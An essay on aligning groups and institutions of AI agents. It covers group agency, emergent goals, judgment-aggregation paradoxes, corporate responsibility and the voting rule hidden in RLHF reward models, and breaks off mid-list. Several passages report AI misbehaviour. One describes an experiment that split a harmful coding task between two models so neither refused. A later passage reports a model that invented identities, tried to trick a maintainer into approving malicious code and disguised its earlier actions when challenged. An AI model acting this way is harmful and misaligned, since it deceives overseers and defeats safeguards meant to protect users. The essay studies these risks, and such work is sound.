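# Aligning groups, institutions and societies of AI agents whose goals emerge from their members

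## What it means to align a group

AI alignment is the branch of AI safety research that studies whether an AI system pursues the goals it ought to pursue. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the dangers of interacting AI systems, points out that nearly all of this research has dealt with one system at a time, often with one person giving the instructions. But people also say that committees, companies, markets and teams of AI programs have goals. "The company wants to enter the Indian market" can be true even if most of its employees would rather it didn't. Before we can ask whether such a group is aligned, we need to know what having a goal means and when a group has one.

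In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List defines an agent as something that has states that represent how things are (its beliefs) and states that encode how it would like things to be (its desires or goals), and that can act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. His example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. The definition doesn't require a brain or consciousness, and it is loose enough to cover people, robots and firms.

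Economists and computer scientists usually write an agent's goals as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) imagine one agent that wants as many bicycles as possible to exist and another that wants as few as possible. If *n* is the number of bicycles, *U*(*n*) = *n* describes the first agent and *U*(*n*) = −*n* the second. Each agent picks the action with the highest average *U*, weighting outcomes by their probability. But a function that gives every outcome the same number is also a utility function, and every action maximizes it, so anything counts as an agent with that goal. Jørgensen and colleagues note that such a description makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either.

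Alignment is the fit between what a system pursues and what it should pursue according to a stated person, group or written standard. The person, group or standard must be stated because the same sales software can be well aligned with a shop's owners and badly aligned with its customers. Hammond and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which an AI system is aligned when it acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organization it works for. They add that some writers use a more demanding definition, which requires that what the system does be good.

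### Predicting a company and a crowd

The usual way to decide whether something has goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a person playing chess against a computer could try to predict its next move. In the physical stance, the player works out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. In the design stance, a player who has the program assumes that the machine runs as designed and traces the instructions, but Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complicated for even their designers to do this. In the intentional stance, the player assumes that the machine is trying to win and has correct information about the board, then works out the best move.

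Ten years later, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, spelled out the last of them, the intentional stance, as a procedure. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those wants in light of those beliefs. One starts by assuming perfect rationality and relaxes the assumption where the thing falls short. Dennett recognized that this procedure can be applied too easily. A lectern could pass for an agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put comes true, but we could already predict that without attributing beliefs or wants to it, so the attribution is as uninformative as a constant utility function.

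Treating a corporation as an agent is more useful than treating a lectern as one. Suppose a supermarket chain learns that a rival is about to open across the road from one of its shops. An observer who treats the chain as a single agent that wants profit and knows about the opening will expect price cuts or a refurbishment at that shop and no change at a shop fifty miles away. The observer can predict this without knowing who the managers are, and the prediction still holds if the pricing manager resigns, because the successor takes over the same targets and reports. Dennett made a similar point about a broker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. He noted that many different people, moving their fingers in different ways, could have placed the order with the same effect on the market, and that someone who tracked only the particles would miss this pattern. Economists routinely treat firms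 as agents, and List suggests that a profit-maximizing firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested utility maximizer better than any human being does.

Real firms fit it less neatly. Understanding Society's *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* (2019), a social science blog post, describes organizations in which disagreements between departments lead to actions that defeat one another and goals that change quickly. The supermarket's response to a rival across the road is fairly easy to predict, but its strategy five years from now probably isn't.

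List's example of a collection that does not qualify as an agent is the people who happen to be on a street at this moment. Assigning them a collective belief or goal does not help predict where the next person will turn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes a trickier case from the philosopher John Searle, in which people sitting on the grass all run for shelter when it starts to rain. Assigning the crowd a goal of getting under the roof predicts nothing beyond what each person's wish to stay dry already predicts. The individual wishes also predict that someone with a good umbrella will stay where she is. Searle contrasts these people with actors who make the same dash as part of a play and so intend something together. For List, even a shared intention is not enough to make a group an agent. Strikers act jointly, but the agents are still the individual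 workers.

### Whether "the group wants" is only a manner of speaking

A skeptic can accept all this and still hold that talk of what a company wants is a figure of speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "The Federal Reserve believes that interest rates ought to remain low." On one reading, this is a useful fiction, since the Federal Reserve has no mind. On another, it is shorthand for saying that most of the bank's officials believe it. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez holds a version of the first reading. According to Fourie's summary in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), Velasquez thinks individual people literally have beliefs and purposes, located in a conscious mind, while collections of people have them only "as if".

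Anyone who gives the behavioral reply concedes a good deal to the skeptic. Dennett wrote in his 1971 paper that it makes no difference whether one calls what one ascribes to the chess computer beliefs or "belief-analogues", because the calculation and the prediction come out the same. Prediction is most of what matters to someone overseeing a team of AI agents. If the overseer can predict what the team will do next by treating it as though it wanted something, that is a good reason to do so, whether or not the team or any of its members has a mind.

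The shorthand reading is a more serious alternative because it implies a different method, polling the members, which sometimes fails. The encyclopedia describes politicians who, under pressure from their constituents, vote for a ban that none of them personally believes in. Anyone who polled their private convictions to predict the vote would get it wrong.

Predictive success justifies treating a group as an agent. It gives only provisional support to List's further claim that group agents are real, because false theories sometimes predict well too. Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, accepts prediction as the test but concludes that treating groups as agents is reliable only under ideal circumstances. Moen argues that members who care more about one question than another have a reason to misreport their view on the lesser question in order to swing the greater one. If enough members do this,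 the group can arrive at a false judgment that makes no sense as the belief of a single rational agent, though an observer who looks at the members and their incentives can explain it easily. Moen's conclusion seems too strong for the supermarket, but this kind of misreporting does happen, so "this group wants X" is a hypothesis about a particular group on a particular matter, and it can be wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues have built a formal test for such hypotheses.

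### Emergent capabilities and emergent goals

The supermarket chain's founders and directors decided that it should make money. AI safety researchers worry more about groups that come to behave as if they had a goal that nobody gave them. Hammond and colleagues discuss this as emergent agency. They define emergent behaviors as those that a complex entity with many interacting parts exhibits but none of its parts exhibits individually.

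Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergence from mere accumulation. Their example of accumulation is a 2024 experiment in which researchers played an adversary with access to two language models, a highly capable one that refused harmful requests and a weaker one that refused less. The researchers split the job of writing vulnerable code so that each model got a part it could do and would not refuse. They succeeded 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for individual models. This is accumulation because the adversary supplied the plan and the models only added their pieces. The distinction is not sharp, and Hammond and colleagues cite the same experiment in a later chapter when they discuss capabilities that no individual agent possesses. It is easier to maintain for goals, since the experiment gives no reason to say that the two models together *wanted* vulnerable code.

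An emergent capability is something a group can do that no member can. An emergent goal is one that predicts what the group does, though it need not be a goal of any member. Hammond and colleagues illustrate both with a termite colony. A single termite may be incapable of building a mound, but the colony builds one proficiently, so building mounds is an emergent capability. It is also an emergent goal, because assuming that the colony is trying to build a mound predicts its behavior very well, while assuming this of a single termite is not very useful.

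The colony has both a shared goal and the ability to achieve it, but a group can have one without the other. It might pursue something it is too weak to achieve. It might also have a dangerous ability but no goal of its own. Hammond and colleagues describe narrow AI tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesizing chemicals. Combined, these tools could design dangerous compounds far beyond the reach of any one of them, but the goal would come from whoever runs them.

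Their example of an emergent goal among AI systems is hypothetical. A large social network runs many moderation bots, some to raise user engagement and others to filter out content that users dislike. Together the bots could systematically shift users' political views, though no bot has a political target. The example leaves out the detail that would settle whether the group has a political goal. If the shift is simply what happens when engagement rises, it is a side effect, and assuming that the bots want to change how people vote doesn't help predict anything beyond what the engagement target already predicts. But an engineer might block one way the bots influence opinion, only for the same shift to return by another way even though engagement falls somewhat, much as termites repair a mound that has been broken open. In that case, assuming a political goal would help predict something that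 nobody would have expected from reading the individual programs.

Hammond and colleagues also mention goals that could help a collective even when they don't help its members, such as gaining power or competing with other groups. For example, agents that come to depend on one another to finish a task might act together to keep the arrangement running, even though none of them would act to preserve itself.

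Emergent agency was still speculative in February 2025, and Hammond and colleagues presented it that way. It is the only risk in their catalog without a case study. They explain in a footnote that they knew of simple construction robots, modeled on termites, that build large structures without central coordination. But they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those that run on large language models, and of none that posed an obvious risk. Later experiments bear on that statement, including those in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026). Forecasters also take the possibility seriously. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes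 by which AI might exceed the abilities of large human organizations.

### Three alignment questions

"Aligning a group" can mean at least three things, and people often confuse them. A bank, for example, might buy an AI model to advise its staff and also give its loan applications to a team of AI agents, with separate agents to collect documents, score the risk and draft the decision.

With the adviser, the problem is to align one AI system with the goals of a group. The difficulty is choosing a standard, because the people in the group disagree. The standard could be whatever the bank has officially decided, or some combination of what its owners, staff and customers want, which may conflict. Correcting the system is comparatively simple, because the developer can retrain the model and the bank can change its instructions or stop using it. Aligning the adviser would still leave problems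 between groups. Hammond and colleagues warn that AI agents that faithfully serve different principals can end up in conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

Aligning a group of AI agents, such as the loan team, means aligning their joint behavior, which here is the loans the team ends up making. The standard might be one that already applies to each agent separately, such as a behavior specification, which is a developer's published statement of how its model should behave. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that a team can fail to meet the standard even if every agent in it does. It says that "Alignment does not compose" and concludes that someone has to establish alignment afresh at each level of organization. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) reports a network of agents in which a hierarchy began to form, although nobody had trained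 any agent to dominate or to gather influence.

The evidence for this is weaker than the slogan suggests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* acknowledges that the experiments use different notions of alignment and that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned before interacting. The experiments therefore show only that the imperfect alignment of present models does not carry over to teams. The claim that even well-aligned agents can do badly together rests more on theory. Hammond and colleagues cite work on how capable, aligned agents may produce disastrous outcomes even when their objectives are arbitrarily similar.

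Correcting a team also differs from correcting a model, because retraining one agent may not change how the group behaves. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) suggests that the company running the agents' platform could change how they interact instead. It could do this without changing any agent's goals. For example, if AI traders in a prediction market herd toward early signals, the company could delay publishing everyone's combined positions. If agents on a shared task form cliques that hoard information, it could redesign their communication channels.

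Aligning the bank itself means aligning an institution that uses AI. An institution is a lasting set of rules, roles and sanctions, so the bonus scheme and the complaints procedure need aligning as much as the software does. The standard comes from outside the bank, from the law or the interests of depositors and the public. If the bank's goals are wrong, an adviser and a loan team that follow them exactly make matters worse.

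List's account of responsibility helps identify who could correct an institution. He distinguishes people who enact a group's decisions, such as managers, from people who authorize them, such as directors, owners and regulators, and from those who designed the organization. All of them have some means of changing what the group does, but a fault in the organization can persist if none of them acts. List gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm. Dismissing any one employee would not have changed the company's safety procedures.

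## A committee whose majority votes contradict each other

The ferry company failed because people at every level of it were careless. But a group can also reach irrational judgments when every member reasons perfectly well. The standard example is a court of three judges that has to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behavior breached it. Judge 1 thinks that the contract was valid but that the defendant kept to it. Judge 2 thinks that the defendant did what the contract forbade, but that the contract was invalid. Judge 3 thinks that the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager devised the case, and List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, lay out the votes like this:

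| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's row is consistent, but the bottom row isn't, because a valid contract and a breach together mean that the defendant is liable. If the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results, the defendant loses. If the same judges, with the same opinions, vote directly on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one.

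The contradiction arises because different judges make up the two majorities. Judges 1 and 3 accept that there was a contract, judges 2 and 3 accept that there was a breach, and only judge 3 accepts both. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* explains that the philosopher Philip Pettit renamed it the discursive dilemma because any group that needs a common position on several linked questions can run into it.

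List and Pettit also give a more extreme example. Three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on a guard against electrocution. They agree to do it if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. If they vote on each condition separately, each passes by two votes to one, which commits the company to buying the guard even though all three employees are against buying it. We can predict what the company will now order and pay for by assuming that it wants the guard, so the voting procedure has given the company an emergent goal.

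A group may also take its votes months apart. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party decides in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defense spending, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. Suppose the party has ruled out borrowing and its members are split into thirds. One third would pay for the tax cut by shrinking the army, another would pay for a bigger army by raising taxes, and the last would cut taxes, enlarge the army and cut other spending. Two thirds then vote for the tax cut, two thirds for the bigger army, and two thirds against cutting other spending. The party has voted for a budget that doesn't balance, even though each member's preferred budget does.

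### The List–Pettit theorem

Majority voting is not especially to blame. List and Pettit proved that a very wide class of aggregation rules has the same defect. They consider a group of at least two people who judge at least two separate propositions, *P* and *Q*, along with "*P* and *Q*" and its denial, "not both *P* and *Q*". Each member's judgments are complete (for every proposition, the member accepts either it or its denial), consistent (the member never accepts both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the other things he or she accepts). The theorem is that no aggregation rule can meet all of these conditions:

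- Universal domain: the rule has to produce a result for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: if two members swap ballots, the result stays the same, so nobody's vote has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition. If the same people support two propositions, the group has to accept both or reject both.
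- Collective rationality: the group's judgments have to be complete, consistent and deductively closed, just as the members' are.

The judges' ballots show why these conditions clash. Let *P* be "the contract was valid" and *Q* be "the defendant breached it". Systematicity and anonymity together mean that the court's decision on a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. Two judges accept *P*, two accept *Q*, and two (judges 1 and 2) accept "not both", so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, deductive closure requires it to accept "*P* and *Q*", which contradicts "not both". If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "*P* and *Q*", because it has rejected "not both". But *P* follows from "*P* and *Q*", and the court has rejected *P*. Both options fail, and universal domain prevents the court from setting these ballots aside.

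The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that requires unanimity or one under which the minority wins. For a larger odd number of members, List and Pettit add people in pairs, one who accepts *P* and *Q* and one who rejects both, which keeps the three totals equal. With an even number, the same method produces a tie between "*P* and *Q*" and "not both", and a rule that treats the two alike can't choose between them. The theorem holds for any kind of member, so it would apply to AI agents that handle a bank's loan applications and vote on whether an applicant's documents are genuine, whether the risk is acceptable and whether to lend.

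Systematicity is the most natural condition to question, but weakening it a little doesn't help much. A judge might ask why the court should settle liability, which depends on the other two questions, in the same way as it settles them, and List and Pettit call the condition demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a later theorem by List and the economist Franz Dietrich that lets a group use different rules for different propositions, as long as the votes on each proposition settle that proposition and the group accepts anything its members accept unanimously. For a set of questions like the court's, the only rules that then give complete and consistent results are dictatorships, in which one member's judgments always become the group's. Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about combining people's rankings follows from this one as a special case.

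### Ways out and their costs

Real committees do reach consistent decisions, so they must be giving something up. A court that votes only on the premises and deduces the rest gives up systematicity. It can then publish reasons that support its verdict, but it may overrule a majority of its members on the conclusion, or all of them, as with the electrical guard. Its members also have to agree on which questions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that nothing about a proposition marks it as a premise, and that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. An employee who is certain that the company can't afford the guard may reason backward and decide that the danger can't be so serious.

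Premise-based voting also rewards dishonesty. Suppose judge 1 cares mainly about the verdict and can guess how the others will vote. Judge 1 believes the contract was valid, but an honest vote on that question helps to make the defendant liable. By voting against the contract, judge 1 reverses the majority on its validity and gets the verdict he or she thinks is right. The court then records a finding that the contract was invalid, which only one judge believes. Voting directly on liability removes this temptation, but it leaves the court with a verdict that has no agreed grounds, since no majority rejects either premise.

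A more general method is to take the questions in a fixed order and let earlier decisions constrain later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these sequential priority rules. They guarantee consistency, because the group doesn't vote on a question that it has already answered by implication. For the three judges, the results are:

| Order of questions | What the court decides by vote | What it must then conclude |
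|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach, liability | Valid contract, breach | Liable |
| Liability, contract, breach | Not liable, valid contract | No breach |
| Liability, breach, contract | Not liable, breach | No valid contract |

The court overrules its own majority on whichever question comes last, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome without changing anyone's opinion. For the political party, the order may depend only on which issue was in the news in January. Members can also still misreport their views. Judge 2, for example, believes there was a breach and may want the court to recognize it. Under the second order in the table, judge 2 can vote "liable" on the first question. Together with judge 3's vote, that commits the court to finding both a breach and a valid contract, even though judge 2 thinks the contract was invalid.

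Delegation gives up anonymity. If one person's judgments always count as the group's, the group is as consistent as that person, but it makes no use of what everyone else knows. List and Pettit describe a milder version in which the delegate steps in only when the majority votes contradict each other, and the members can appeal the delegate's decisions. They think many companies work roughly like this. The directors have authority to keep the company's positions coherent, and the shareholders can revolt if the directors use that authority badly. Members keep more influence under the milder version, so they also keep some of their reasons to vote tactically.

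A group could also take a position only when a large enough majority supports it. With *k* questions, consistency is guaranteed if the group accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members then dissent from each accepted proposition, so even if no one dissents twice, the dissenters from all *k* propositions can't add up to the whole group. At least one member must therefore accept everything the group accepts, and that member is consistent. But the court has three questions, so it would need more than two thirds, which for three judges means all of them. On the votes in the first table, it would decide nothing. List and Pettit comment that a group like this would mostly be "in a state of suspended animation".

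The least painful solution is for the members' disagreements to follow a pattern. If an odd number of members can be lined up in one order so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of those who say no, the person in the middle is always in the majority. The majority's judgments are then that person's judgments and can't conflict. Discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern, but this isn't guaranteed, and List and Pettit cite research on how discussion can polarize a group instead.

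### Whether a group's judgments are more than its members'

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit used this result to argue that some groups are agents over and above their members. Pettit had argued in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) that any group that avows purposes will face the discursive dilemma, and that it has to resolve it by imposing reason on the group as a whole rather than on each member separately. A party that promises a tax cut and a bigger army has to work out how to pay for both, even if each member's own budget is reasonable. But by the theorem, a group that needs to be sure of consistency can't always let the votes on each question decide that question. On some questions it will have to hold a view that the votes don't support, so polling the members on those questions would give the wrong answer about the group's view.

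In List's later summary, the members' attitudes determine the group's "holistically", meaning that the group's view on one question can depend on what the members think about all the others. In extreme cases, no member shares the group's view. *Group agency and social ontology*, List's description of his research, still says that group agency has "individualistic" foundations, because the group's attitudes depend on those of its members.

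So the claim is weaker than the title of Pettit's paper might suggest. An observer who has all the ballots and knows the court's procedure can work out the verdict without mentioning what the court believes. The ballots alone aren't enough, because two courts with identical judges but different procedures can reach opposite verdicts. This is useful to anyone trying to align a group. The three employees already think the guard is a bad idea, so persuading them of it would achieve nothing, but changing the voting procedure would change the decision.

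The philosopher Kirk Ludwig accepts that institutions are complicated but denies that they are agents. Bratman, in *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, a review of Ludwig's 2017 book of that name, illustrates this with the US Supreme Court's 1896 ruling that segregation was constitutional. For Ludwig, saying that the Court ruled this way means that a ruling to that effect took place and that its only agents were the people who were then members of the Court, not the Court itself. On his account, socially accepted rules determine who counts as a member and what each role involves.

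Ludwig also argues that institutions don't have enough thoughts to be agents. A person who believes that it will rain also has beliefs about clouds, umbrellas and getting wet, and many philosophers think that nobody could have the first belief without a web of related ones. Ludwig extends this requirement to every agent. He concludes that a committee isn't an agent, because its mind could be "quite empty except for a handful of thoughts".

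Bratman reports that List and Pettit accept the requirement that an agent have a rich web of connected judgments, but reply that some groups meet it, because a group that deals with discursive dilemmas has to keep its judgments connected. This reply works better for groups with a long record. A court that has followed its own precedents for a century has thousands of judgments, each constraining what it can decide next, while three judges who meet for one case have only three between them. Bratman prefers to question whether every agent needs such a web. Perhaps human agency is only one kind of agency, and institutions have another kind that needs less. That seems right if prediction is the test, since the intentional stance predicts a chess computer's moves even though the computer has no opinions about anything but chess.

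Bratman also finds odd consequences in Ludwig's account of membership. Ludwig treats shareholders as the members of a corporation, so talk of what the corporation does isn't directly about its managers unless they own shares. He also requires members to intend, together with others, that the institution should work. A judge who works only for the salary might lack that intention, and then the judge's actions wouldn't be part of what the state does. Bratman suggests also counting people who follow the rules because of incentives the committed members set up. Ludwig could accept this change and still deny that the institution is an agent, so the membership problem doesn't settle the main dispute.

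Moen challenges a different step in the argument. List and Pettit need group judgments that can't be attributed to the members, and Moen's point about misreporting suggests that these may be rare. Suppose judge 1 votes against the contract to get the verdict they think is right, as in the earlier example, and judge 2 votes against the breach for the same reason. The court then records no contract, no breach and no liability, so the procedure has no contradiction to resolve. Voting on the premises now gives the same verdict as voting on the conclusion, and the two judges' wishes explain that verdict. The example depends on the judges being able to guess each other's votes and being willing to sign findings they think are false. It shows that the dilemma alone doesn't make a group an agent, because we also have to know whether its members vote sincerely.

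Rovane (2014) criticizes List and Pettit for not taking group agency far enough. They combine realism about group agents with the view that human beings are the natural persons, and Rovane calls the combination unstable. In Rovane's view, rational unity always takes effort and will to achieve, even in a human being, and groups, whole human lives and parts of a human being can all achieve it. If so, the human members don't have the privileged status that List and Pettit give them.

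### Responsibility for what a company does

The dispute matters most when a group does harm. Fourie traces the modern debate to the philosopher Peter French, who argued in 1979 that a corporation has an internal decision structure, consisting of an organizational chart and decision-making rules. This structure combines the acts and intentions of individuals into what can properly be called the corporation's decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members, and that the corporation merely carries out their intentions, even if it also shapes them. The employee-owned company is awkward for Velasquez because nobody there intends to buy the guard. He could correctly answer that they all intended to follow the voting procedure, but they would then be answerable for adopting the procedure rather than for wanting the result.

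*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) defends the view that organized groups, if they are moral agents, can bear responsibility that doesn't reduce to their members'. List takes this to support both civil and criminal liability for corporations. He is concerned about responsibility gaps, which he defines in the 2021 paper, following the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap arises when an entity that can act, but that nobody treats as responsible, does something a normal person would have been responsible for, and no one else is fully responsible for it. The ferry disaster left such a gap. Holding the company itself responsible could have filled it, for example through penalties against its assets or its license to operate.

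Filling a gap is not a good enough reason to blame something, however. A hurricane can cause enormous damage without the hurricane or anyone else being at fault. List therefore sets three conditions for an entity to be fit to be held responsible. It must be able to make judgments about right and wrong and respond to them, have access to the information it needs to do so, and have control over its choices. He thinks well-organized companies can meet the first condition through, for example, compliance departments and ethics committees. People can raise a moral objection with such a company and get an answer, a property that Pettit calls conversability. A skeptic might object that the employees are really the ones answering, but List replies that how the organization produces the answer doesn't matter, as long as it responds to moral reasons as an organization.

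### List's comparison of groups with AI systems

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* applies this account to machines. List argues that companies and autonomous AI systems are both goal-directed agents, distinct from any individual human, that can greatly affect society. He suggests that group agents can be seen as a special case of AI that runs on social rather than electronic "hardware". On this view, corporate responsibility is already an example of AI responsibility, and our long experience of regulating companies can guide how we regulate machines.

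List acknowledges that companies and AI systems are not quite alike. Humans make up a company, but they normally only design, build and operate an AI system. A company's attitudes depend wholly on its members' attitudes, which makes it tempting to reduce one to the other, so List needed the impossibility theorem to show why that fails. He has no such theorem for AI systems and thinks he doesn't need one, because human attitudes influence an AI system's behavior without constituting it, much as parents influence how their adult children behave. But this comparison assumes that the system is already fairly autonomous, so it is less convincing for a system that a company controls closely.

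List proposes that regulators allow powerful organizations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they have structures that make them fit to be held responsible. Autonomous AI systems would have to meet similar conditions, or human legal representatives would have to take full responsibility for them. Assets or insurance might be needed to cover compensation. Where a system can't be a moral agent, he suggests strict liability, under which its owners or operators pay for any harm it does even if they weren't negligent. He wants to prevent companies from escaping blame by saying that "the algorithm did it".

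List would consider giving AI systems some derivative rights if this served the interests of people and other beings that matter for their own sake. A university has rights of this kind. It can own buildings and sign contracts because this benefits society, not because the university matters for its own sake. List would not give AI systems or companies anything like human rights unless they were conscious or could become so. He thinks that companies and the AI systems of 2021 were not conscious because they lacked the dense internal feedback found in mammals' brains. This view relies mainly on integrated information theory, one of several competing theories of consciousness, and List allows that computers built more like brains might be conscious.

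Critics have mostly objected to the licensing rule. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's paper, argues that requiring moral agency is too demanding. Hospitals already injure and misdiagnose many patients. If a diagnostic system does better than doctors but can't reason morally, banning it would lead to more deaths, and regulators can monitor and withdraw it without treating it as a moral agent. The comment also objects that List's alternative, transferring liability to people, seems unfair. The responsibility gap exists only because nobody is fully to blame, so strict liability makes someone who isn't fully to blame pay for everything. Directors have at least agreed to answer for their company, but nobody has agreed to answer for an AI system that keeps changing after it is sold. The comment instead proposes no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would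 compensate patients without blaming anyone.

The objection to requiring moral agency seems sound for medicine, but the objection to strict liability is less persuasive where a company chooses to deploy a system and profits from it. The comment already addresses this case, saying that we would then simply be applying ordinary corporate responsibility. That reply undermines List's claim that the AI case needs its own rule, but the injured person would still have someone to sue. No-fault insurance also gives developers less reason to be careful than strict liability does, unless premiums rise with the harm a system causes.

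Fourie objects instead that List is concerned mainly with moral agency, while the law needs something more modest. A legal agent is one whose actions can create rights and duties, and Fourie argues that we can ask whether an AI system should be one without first deciding whether it is a moral agent. This objection applies better to List's licensing rule than to his discussion of rights, where he separates legal from moral status himself. Fourie's examples show why the matter has become more pressing since 2021. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented several identities during security tests and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. A system that behaves like this may be able to discuss moral reasons, so conversation alone is a poor test of whether it responds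 to them.

More recently, philosophers have turned to groups that contain both people and machines. The first talk scheduled for the University of Oxford's 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* was by David Storrs-Fox, on whether a mixed group of humans and AI systems can be blameworthy. Such groups don't fit List's distinction between the people who make up a company and the people who merely build a machine. An AI system with a vote on a committee is part of the group agent, and its developer has influenced that vote but may never have heard of the committee.

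## Setting an AI's goals from many people's rankings

Training an AI system usually includes a kind of vote among people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the developer pays people, known as annotators, to say which of two responses they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that scores responses, so that its scores match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying too far from the way it wrote before. The reward model is in effect a utility function assembled from many people's choices.

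Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey how social choice theory, the mathematical study of aggregation rules, applies to this problem. They point out that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one right answer. That is reasonable when annotators are checking arithmetic, but when they disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion, there may be no right answer, and the scores determine whose view prevails. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a "hidden ballot in the loss function", where the loss function is the formula that measures how badly the scores fit the annotators' choices.

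### The voting rule inside a reward model

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They proved that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their third.

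Suppose three people rank A over B over C, and two people rank B over C over A:

| | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 each | 0 each | 6 |
| B | 1 each | 2 each | 7 |
| C | 0 each | 1 each | 2 |

Three of the five people prefer A to B, but B wins on points, 7 to 6. C changes the result even though nobody ranks it first, because A would win if only A and B were on the ballot. The two people who favor B rank C between B and A, so each gives B a 2-point lead over A. The three who favor A each give it only a 1-point lead over B.

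A reward model also ranks B first. The usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the probability of someone preferring response *y* to response *z* is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))), where *r* is the score. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 1 means about 73%. If the developer asks these five people about each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are roughly 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model then predicts that people prefer B to A 58% of the time, although 60% of them prefer A. Three scores have only two independent gaps between them, which can't match all three percentages, and because all five people prefer B to C, the fit raises B's score.

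The general proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. A higher-scoring response has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so ranking responses by score is the same as ranking them by average win rate, which is their Borda count divided by a constant. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any score, neither of which is quite true in practice.

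B may well be the better answer here, since two of the five people put A last and, as Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda count favors responses that many people find acceptable over polarizing ones. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. But developers can switch rules without meaning to, through a step that an engineer might regard as cleaning the data. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before fitting the reward model, which changes the rule to Copeland's. Copeland's rule ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so A now comes first.

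C could also be a clumsier paraphrase of B. Voting theorists call such near-copies clones, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) warns that Borda count is badly vulnerable to them. Restaurants rarely have clones, but a chatbot can write fifty versions of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many other possible answers. It works only if people's preferences change gradually as the wording changes, and the developer still has to decide when two answers count as similar.

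Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If two of the three people who favor A pretend to prefer C to B, B falls to 5 points and A wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that annotators who care about the resulting model have a reason to misreport what they think.

### Arrow's theorem and a three-way cycle

Under Borda count, opinions about C affect the choice between A and B. Suppose the two people who put A last move it above C, so that they rank B over A over C. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but A now beats B by 8 points to 7. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that avoiding this is very costly. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, can meet all of these conditions:

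- Universal domain: as in the List–Pettit theorem, the rule has to work for every possible set of ballots.
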